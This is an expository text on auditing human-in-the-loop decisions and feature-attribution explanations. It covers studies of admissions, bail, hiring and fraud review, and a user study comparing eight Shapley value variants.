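Many organisations treat a model's score as advice and let a person decide. That person may have read a letter, met the applicant or listened to a lawyer, and the records may contain none of it. An analyst who can run the model can then explain the score but not the person's decision. Dutta and colleagues prove a theorem for this situation about how much of a disparity a distributional explanation leaves unexplained.

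### A simulated admissions committee

Their example is a simulated graduate school. As before, Z is 1 for men and 0 for women. Two kinds of ability, both unrelated to gender, also matter: U1 is 1 for a tenth of applicants and U2 is 1 for half of them. The records contain three features:

grades: X1 = U1
GRE score: X2 = Z + U2
recommendation letters: X3 = U2

In this example, the GRE, an American test for graduate applicants, gives men an extra point. An automated score combines the three features as F = Z + U1 + 2U2. A human reader then adds a mark, N, which is 1 for a random tenth of applicants and 0 for the rest, so the final decision is Ŷ = F + N. The analyst sees the three features and Ŷ, but not the formula for F or the reader's mark.

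The disparity in the automated score is about 0.65 bits. The reader's random marks blur the difference between men and women, which reduces the disparity in the final decision to about 0.48 bits. Dutta and colleagues chart the potential contributions they estimated from 10,000 simulated applicants. Calculated exactly from their definitions, the contributions are about 0.44 bits for the GRE, 0.04 for the letters and 0 for the grades. The letters get a share although they are unrelated to gender, as the neutral score did in the second college example.

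The paper also suggests that the committee might be using a second formula, X1 + 2·X2 − X3. This is an error, because that formula equals 2Z + U1 + U2, which counts gender twice and is not the stated score. The error does not affect the results, which depend only on Ŷ.

### The part that features leave unexplained

The potential contributions add up to the information about gender that the decisions share with all the recorded features together. The rest of the disparity is information unique to the decisions. Therefore

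sum of potential contributions = I(Z;Ŷ) − Uni(Z:Ŷ|X)

The theorem as printed leaves out the sum and appears to describe a single feature, but its proof covers the sum.

The reader's marks in the simulation are noise unrelated to gender, so the three contributions add up to the full 0.48 bits. But the simulation is a poor test of the theorem, because the contributions would still have added up to the total if the reader had given every man an extra point. Subtracting the letters from the GRE score gives Z, so the features reveal every applicant's gender, and the decisions can't add any information about it.

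In a simpler example, the recorded feature does not fully explain the decisions. Suppose the only recorded feature is a test score, U, which is high for half of the men and half of the women. The admissions reader admits only men with high scores.

| Applicants | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 admitted | 100 refused |
| Women | 100 refused | 100 refused |

The college admits a quarter of all applicants, so the uncertainty about a decision is 0.811 bits. Knowing that an applicant is a woman removes all of it, while knowing that an applicant is a man leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the disparity is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The test score contains no information about gender, so it shares no such information with the decisions. Its potential contribution is therefore zero, and all 0.311 bits are unexplained.

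The score still matters for admission, because nobody with a low score gets in. Its contribution is zero only because it cannot explain any of the difference between men and women.

### Two readers who leave the same records

A remainder does not prove that the reader is biased. Suppose the college requires a mathematics course that 60% of men and 20% of women have taken, whatever their test scores, and the application records don't show who took it. A careful reader admits everyone with a high score who took the course, which is 30% of men and 10% of women. The disparity is about 0.047 bits, all of it unexplained. A biased reader who ignores the course and admits a random 60% of high-scoring men and 20% of high-scoring women would leave identical records and therefore the same remainder.

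Even if the college recorded the course, the potential contributions would still not distinguish the two readers, because gender varies with the decisions and with the recorded features in the same way for both. The remainder would then be zero for both readers, and all of the disparity would be attributed to the features.

A better test would compare men and women who have taken the course and have the same score. The careful reader admits all those with high scores, while the biased reader admits men three times as often as women.

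A reader can also discriminate entirely through recorded features. If the records list each applicant's school, a reader who wants fewer women can reject everyone from a girls' school. The recorded features then fully determine the decision, so the remainder is zero. The school receives a potential contribution, but the analyst cannot tell from this number why the reader used the school.

Human judgment can reduce a disparity or add to one, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on both outcomes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm advises the staff who decide which child welfare calls to investigate. The gap between investigation rates for Black and white children was 9% when staff used their own judgment, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, judges overrode recommended bail conditions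 with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Potential contributions divide only the disparity that remains after staff have decided, so they cannot show that staff narrowed a larger one. An analyst who has both the algorithm's recommendations and the final decisions can check this by measuring the disparity in each.

### Whether physicians know more than a risk score

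Researchers can also test whether people use unrecorded information relevant to their task. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) did this with physicians' decisions about whether to hospitalise 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine recorded characteristics, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but a physician can ask about them.

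The researchers counted hospitalisation as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within 30 days.

The test pairs patients who have identical values for all nine characteristics and swaps the physicians' decisions within some of the pairs. Suppose a physician hospitalised one patient who needed it and discharged a matching patient who did not. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If physicians knew nothing useful beyond the nine characteristics, a swap would be as likely to remove errors as to add them.

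| Pairs tested | Pairs that did not match exactly | Swaps that would add errors | Swaps that would remove errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 250 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 500 | 0 | 21 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| 1,808 | 265 | 66 | 4 |

Most swaps change nothing, because the two patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. Only 44 of the 1,000 matching pairs could provide evidence, and 42 of those favoured the physicians. If each of the 44 had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of a result at least this favourable would be less than one in ten billion.

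The physicians were nevertheless less accurate than a simple rule. They hospitalised 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. A rule of hospitalising only patients with a risk score above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients and admitted 98% of those who needed care, compared with the physicians' 99%. An algorithm can therefore outperform people who have information it lacks, but a hospital that replaced the physicians with the rule would lose that information.

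The test assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, an important weakness that Alur and colleagues acknowledge. Here it might, because only a patient in hospital can have an urgent hospital procedure. If some discharged patients would have had the procedure had they stayed, the physicians would look better informed than they were. The study reduces this problem because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers could see which discharged patients came back.

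The test also detects only useful information. If a physician's decisions depended on an irrelevant fact about the patient, they would be noisier but contain no more information about who needed care. An auditor looking for discrimination could use the same method with race in place of the medical outcome. This would show whether decisions were related to race among patients with the same recorded characteristics, but not whether an unrecorded medical reason explained the relationship.

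More recent research also finds that some people make good use of information that an algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) studied college advisers who received an algorithm's warnings about students at risk of dropping out. It estimates that about two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly aimed at particular students because of context the algorithm did not have. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. When researchers gave a model more information about the cases, it became better at predicting those judges' decisions but worse at predicting the decisions of judges who did less well than the algorithm. The sample is small, but the result suggests that more information helps only some decision-makers.

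### What judges see in a photograph

An analyst can sometimes find a record of a factor that the official data leave out. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether defendants await trial in jail or at home. The researchers had the usual court data on 51,751 cases and the photograph taken after each arrest. The photographs show defendants' faces, which judges see but typical datasets omit.

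One model predicted detention from the charge, prior record, age and gender, another predicted it from the photograph alone, and a third combined the two. Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen detained defendant above a randomly chosen released one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The combined model achieved 0.780 and the photograph model 0.625, so the photograph model's improvement over guessing was 45% of the combined model's (0.125 of 0.280). By the share of variation explained, another common measure, the figure was 27%.

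These figures credit the photograph with everything it can predict on its own, as in the Shapley ordering where the photograph comes first. Some of that overlaps with the court data, since a photograph also reveals approximate age and usually gender. Still, the photograph-based predictions were strongly related to judges' decisions. Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest, while the difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. Race, skin colour and facial features already known from psychology explained little of the photograph's predictive power.

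To find out what the model had detected, the researchers altered artificial faces until its prediction rose or fell, then asked people to describe the differences. People repeatedly mentioned how well groomed the faces looked and how heavy they were. The model predicted less detention for defendants with well-groomed or heavier faces, and judges also detained them less often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of defendants for grooming, and by 7 points for facial heaviness.

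Altering a face and rerunning the model that imitates the judge is an intervention on the model, much like changing the race entry in a copy of COMPAS. It shows what the model uses, but the judge might be responding to something else that goes with a person's appearance. Judges also hear from police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and sometimes relatives, and the data contain none of these statements.

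Ludwig and Mullainathan tested one innocent explanation, that judges use appearance as a sign of risk. The detention rate was 0.61 higher for each one-unit rise in predicted rearrest risk and 0.70 higher for each one-unit rise in the photograph-based prediction. If judges cared about faces only because of risk, one unit of the photograph-based prediction would have to correspond to 0.70 / 0.61, or about 1.14, units of rearrest risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to only 0.61 units.

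Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the explanation works only if the relationship between faces and rearrest is nearly five times as strong for them as for released defendants. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors.

Members of the public also played the role of judge in an experiment. Each participant saw a criminal record and a face that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less well groomed, or heavier or thinner. Participants were more likely to detain people who looked less well groomed or had thinner faces. Random assignment rules out any hidden link between the face and the rest of the case, so appearance caused the difference in these hypothetical decisions. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proven the same effect on real judges.

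*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) uses records to find the rules that judges appear to follow. It finds that judges often follow rules, but that different judges follow different ones and reach different results in similar cases. The method also ranks variables by importance. If race ranks highly for a judge, that could be because the judge relies heavily on it or because race is related to something the judge heard in court.

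### Fictitious applications to 108 companies

Outsiders can intervene on a decision system that includes people, even without access to its software or records, by sending it applications. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and aimed to send eight applications to every job. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white name. A computer assigned education, work history and other details at random.

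Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for the other details. Chance decided which name went on which application, so factors such as a recruiter being tired or short of staff affected both groups equally on average. The researchers therefore did not need to know who had read the applications, what software had ranked them or what else the employer had considered.

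As with the name swaps in tests of language models, the result is an effect of names, which can also suggest social class. Kline and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in how employers treated different names within the same racial and gender group, which supports their view that the names mainly conveyed race and gender.

The average gap conceals large differences between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had almost the same contact rate overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap between the sexes had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. As in the third college example, the combined figures don't show these differences.

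Identifying which companies discriminate is harder than measuring the average racial gap. A typical company received fewer than 800 applications, so at an average contact rate its measured gap could easily be wrong by 3 percentage points by chance. The researchers used a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%. It identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, of which about one is likely to be a mistake.

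The experiment cannot show how those companies came to discriminate. Gaps varied little across the outside firms that run employers' hiring websites, which suggests that screening software was not the main reason companies differed. Gaps were much smaller at companies where calls to applicants came from a few central phone numbers, so the way a company organises hiring may matter. But the researchers did not assign software or hiring procedures at random, so these findings are only associations.

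The experiment would also miss any discrimination that begins at interviews, because fictitious applicants cannot attend them. It covers only entry-level jobs and applicants with the qualifications the researchers gave them. Like other name swaps, it leaves out whatever differs between real Black and white applicants besides their names.

### Changing the score that a reader sees

An organisation that controls its own process can test how much its staff rely on a model. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, admissions officers at a selective US university reviewed 19,545 real applications during the 2022 admissions cycle. Two models predicted each applicant's chance of admission, and the officers saw one of the two predictions, chosen at random, as a score from 1 to 10. The models used the same method, but one had learned from two years of past applications and the other from only one.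 Their scores differed for 73% of applicants. The models were about equally accurate, so the university never had to show officers a score it knew to be worse.

In the experiment, when the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Yet admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, so an analyst with only the records could conclude that the score strongly influenced the officers.

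The two findings are compatible because the model and the officers assessed the same applications. An applicant with excellent grades and essays will tend to get a high score and to impress the officers, even if the officers ignore the score. The officers also read recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports, which the model never received. An interventional explanation of the model could show exactly how grades affect the score, but it would explain little of why the officers admitted someone.

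The experiment does not rule out an effect of the score. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points in applicants' chances of getting in to a rise of about 1.1. Only about 4% of the applicants in this comparison got in, so a rise at the upper end would increase their chances by more than a quarter.

The paper's table of effects by size of disagreement also mistakenly reverses the signs for applicants who got the higher score from the first model, as the admission rates beside them show. With the signs corrected, showing the higher score raised admissions by about 1.7 percentage points on average where the models differed by two or three points, but lowered admissions where they differed by five. A real effect should grow with the difference between the scores, so this pattern may be chance, but it is another reason not to treat the effect as zero.

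### When nobody records the steps

At a public employment agency in Barcelona, the effects of staff and software are much harder to separate. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines about 497,000 records of candidates considered for jobs between 2017 and 2022. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's requirements into search terms, the commercial platform TalentClue returns a list of candidates, and the analyst chooses whom to put forward. The company behind TalentClue does not disclose how the platform matches or ranks people.

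Men and women had similar results overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at only 79% of the men's rate. The platform could have ranked women lower, the analysts could have chosen search terms that favoured men or could have passed over women on the list, or the men could have been better qualified. The records do not include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, and nearly a quarter of them do not give the candidate's gender.

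Potential contributions would help little here. They could show how much of the disparity the recorded features share, but any remainder could come from the platform, the analysts or the missing qualifications. The agency keeps no record of the analysts' search terms, their reasons for choosing candidates, or whom the platform left out.

Better records would narrow the possible explanations even if the company never disclosed its formula. If the agency saved each search and the full list of eligible candidates, an auditor could see whether women dropped out before or after an analyst looked at the results. The agency could also add fictitious candidates to a test copy of the database and change one detail at a time, which would show how each change affects the platform's results without involving the analysts. To test the analysts, it could give several of them the same list with the names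 randomly changed.

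## Fraud analysts shown eight versions of the same explanation

Organisations that leave the final decision to a person often show that person an explanation of the model's score. The reader sees a few bars beside the score and usually doesn't know which formula produced them. Sarpong and Commey say the choice of formula for filling in missing features is often the most consequential one in a Shapley explanation. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether that choice also matters to the people who read the explanations.

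### The experiment

Thirty-seven people reviewed 3,735 cases, or about 100 each. The cases came from five datasets, one on card payments, two on credit, one on income and one on health in pregnancy. For each dataset the researchers trained a logistic regression and a model built from decision trees.

Participants saw the model's risk score, its rank among other scores and the case data. Most also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

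The researchers kept the layout the same and randomly varied which of eight versions of the Shapley value produced the bars, without telling participants which one they were seeing. In some cases, they showed no explanation. Each participant worked under several of these conditions, so a difference between versions is unlikely to be due only to one group being better at the task.

Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Of the 37 participants, five were professional fraud analysts, and most of the others knew more about the method than about the cases. Twenty-five participants had experience with Shapley explanations, but for each dataset, at most 38% said they knew the subject.

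The eight versions differ only in the values that stand in for unknown features. The interventional version, called "marginal" in the study, copies them all from one recorded case. A similar version draws each value separately, as Datta and colleagues did for the moving company. The conditional version favours recorded cases that resemble the one under review on the known features. The "filtered" version uses only cases with scores in a chosen range, as a lender may compare a refused applicant with those who were narrowly approved.

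### Reading the odds ratios

The study reports most of its results as odds ratios. If 40% of reviews without an explanation end in strong confidence, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 means multiplying those odds by 1.58, which gives 1.05, or 51% of reviews. An odds ratio of 1.11 would give 43%, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

The comparison group depends on the outcome. For accuracy and confidence, it is the reviews without an explanation. Analysts can't rate the clarity of an explanation they haven't seen, so the researchers compared each version's clarity rating with the average for all eight. A clarity ratio of 1.52 therefore means that analysts found that version clearer than average. It doesn't show whether the explanation made the case clearer than having no explanation.

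| Source of the missing values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Top feature recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| One recorded case (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| A separate draw for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
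| Similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| An altered case with a target result | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Cases with scores in a chosen range (filtered) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

The last column shows how often a fast estimate of the Shapley values had the same top feature as a slower calculation.

### More confidence, no more accuracy

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out an effect. For the conditional version, the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.68 to 1.44. If participants were right 75% of the time without an explanation, this corresponds to an accuracy of 67% to 81% with one. The range for the interventional version is 61% to 77%. A bank would care about much smaller changes.

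The results for confidence are clearer. Conditional values raised confidence, with an interval of roughly 1.23 to 2.02. The interval for interventional values, 0.87 to 1.42, includes 1, so they may have had no effect. Each ratio uses no explanation as the baseline, so together they are weaker evidence of a difference between the two methods than a direct comparison would be. But given their standard errors, the two estimates are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

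An analyst who feels surer has less reason to recheck a borderline payment or ask a colleague, so added confidence without added accuracy is a drawback. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but their evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would check whether participants followed wrong scores more often when they had an explanation.

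The model's errors affected participants' accuracy much more than any explanation did. Each unit of error in the score multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.19. Participants may have followed the score when it was wrong, or the same cases may have been hard for both the participants and the model.

The interventional and conditional bars both explain the model's score, not the participant's decision. The researchers logged each case's features along with the participant's decision, so an analyst could look for a distributional explanation of the decisions themselves, though any unrecorded factors the participants weighed would limit it.

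### What participants found clear

Participants rated the version that draws values separately clearest, although it creates more unrealistic combinations than copying values from one recorded case. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations true to the model may be easier to understand than ones that reflect complicated patterns in the data.

The other ratings don't fit that idea well. The ordinary interventional version is also true to the model, yet its clarity ratio of 1.18 is slightly below the conditional version's 1.23. The versions that fill in zeros or equally likely values also ignore correlations, but participants found both confusing, and they lengthened the typical review by 16% and 11%, respectively. Part of the reason may be that zero is an odd reference point for a feature such as age.

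It is also unclear how much better separate draws are than copying from one case. The two versions mostly agreed on the order of the features, and for a linear model they are identical. Their clarity ratios of 1.52 and 1.18 have standard errors of 0.19 and 0.14, so chance could account for the difference.

A participant who calls an explanation clear may still misread it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), a study of medical risk predictions, used a better check. Participants chose the meaning of a feature's percentage from several options, such as the change in predicted risk when the feature moves to a baseline value, or the portion of the risk associated with the feature. A similar question in the fraud study could have shown whether anyone mistook a conditional value for a statement about what the model uses.

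Even specialists may well make such mistakes. In interviews with 11 data scientists and a survey of 197, *Interpreting Interpretability* found that they trusted tools such as SHAP too much and that few could accurately describe the tools' charts. Kumar and colleagues point out that there is no standard procedure for turning Shapley values into a statement about a model's behaviour, so developers rely on their own idea of what the numbers represent.

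### How well the software estimated each version

The payment data has 54 features, too many to evaluate every possible set of them, and fraud systems need an answer within milliseconds. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to estimate all of a case's Shapley values in one step, then compared these estimates with those from a slower method that samples many sets of features.

For interventional values, the two methods agreed on the most important feature in 80% of cases, and their top-three lists overlapped by 84%. For conditional values, the figures were 63% and 72%, and agreement on the top feature varied widely between datasets and models. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that conditional values are generally harder to estimate.

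Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the estimates were accurate enough to attribute the differences between versions to how each version was defined. That is reasonable for most versions but hard to accept for the conditional one, since more than a third of its charts ranked a different feature first than the slower calculation did. The experiment tested the approximate conditional values that a fast system would produce, and exact values might have affected participants differently.

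The two versions with the least accurate estimates also raised confidence the most. Inaccuracy probably wasn't the cause, because filling in averages raised confidence almost as much and had a recovery rate of 83%. But participants' confidence clearly wasn't evidence that the chart was right.

The slower calculation is also an approximation, which filled in missing features from a background set of only 100 cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that the background is part of the definition, so two programs with different backgrounds may be estimating different quantities. The 63% figure therefore measures agreement between two estimates, both of which could be some distance from the conditional values for the whole population.

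### Quality scores that did not predict the ratings

Researchers usually judge explanations with automatic tests because experiments with people are slow and expensive. One common test removes features in order, from most to least important, and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another measures sparsity, meaning how concentrated the credit is on a few features, on the theory that people find short explanations easier to understand.

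None of the standard measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Filling in zeros did best on the removal test but worst on clarity. The filtered version produced the sparsest explanations, but participants found it confusing. Across all cases, greater sparsity was associated with lower confidence.

The chart always showed four bars, which limits what we can conclude from the sparsity result. Participants could see whether one bar was much longer than the others, but not whether the remaining credit was spread over two more features or fifty. The experiment did not test whether people prefer a chart with fewer bars.

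A measure that fails to predict confidence can still be useful. The removal test is meant to check whether an explanation identifies the features the model relies on, which participants could not judge from the chart. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping such measures for debugging and measuring the effect on people separately.

### Other experiments with people

No other published user study appears to compare conditional with interventional values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports an experiment in which 34 people saw a small decision tree that predicted a disease from fever and cough, then divided a 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. Most split it equally, as Shapley values do. This supports the rule for sharing credit, but the task did not involve correlated features, so the result doesn't show how to fill in missing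 features.

Other studies compare Shapley values with different kinds of explanation. Two earlier experiments, both involving Feedzai researchers, are the closest in setting and used the same three professional fraud analysts. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, found that analysts were most accurate with the transaction data alone. Adding the model's score made them faster but less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered some of the lost accuracy.

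Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) and did not find that benefit. They reduced the share of fraudulent transactions from half to 15%, to match the merchant's real review queue, and let analysts pass a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague. Their main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, which accounts for the size of each transaction and the cost of each kind of mistake.

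| What analysts saw besides the data | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Score and SHAP values | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The differences in revenue were not statistically significant. An explanation that listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp, did no worse than a real one. Analysts saw the SHAP explanation first and may later have learned to ignore the charts, which could partly explain why they took longer with SHAP.

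Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with only the score, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME, a method that approximates the model near one case with a simpler one. The increases with LIME and a third method, TreeInterpreter, were statistically significant, but the increase with SHAP was not. The analysts did not pass fewer transactions on when they felt surer, so the added confidence had no visible effect on what they did. In the 2026 experiment, participants could not pass a case on.

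A larger study with a different task found at most a small benefit. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 online workers which of two models would better predict Airbnb prices. Those who saw SHAP values chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw random numbers in the same kind of chart.

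### Why better explanations may not produce better decisions

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and its score gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them, because the explanation adds no information about the case. The proof covers all eight versions in the fraud study, where participants could look up the data behind every score.

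The proof assumes an ideal analyst who knows exactly how features, scores and outcomes are related in the population. An explanation might still help a real analyst notice something important in a long file. Any benefit has to come from this kind of help, and the evidence for it is weak so far. Guo and colleagues cite a review of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions.

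The fraud study used tabular data and short tasks, so it cannot show what happens when analysts see the same kind of chart every day for a year and learn when to distrust it. It also left out causal Shapley values, which take too long to compute for a fast fraud system, so it does not test Heskes and colleagues' argument that those values suit the way people think about causes.
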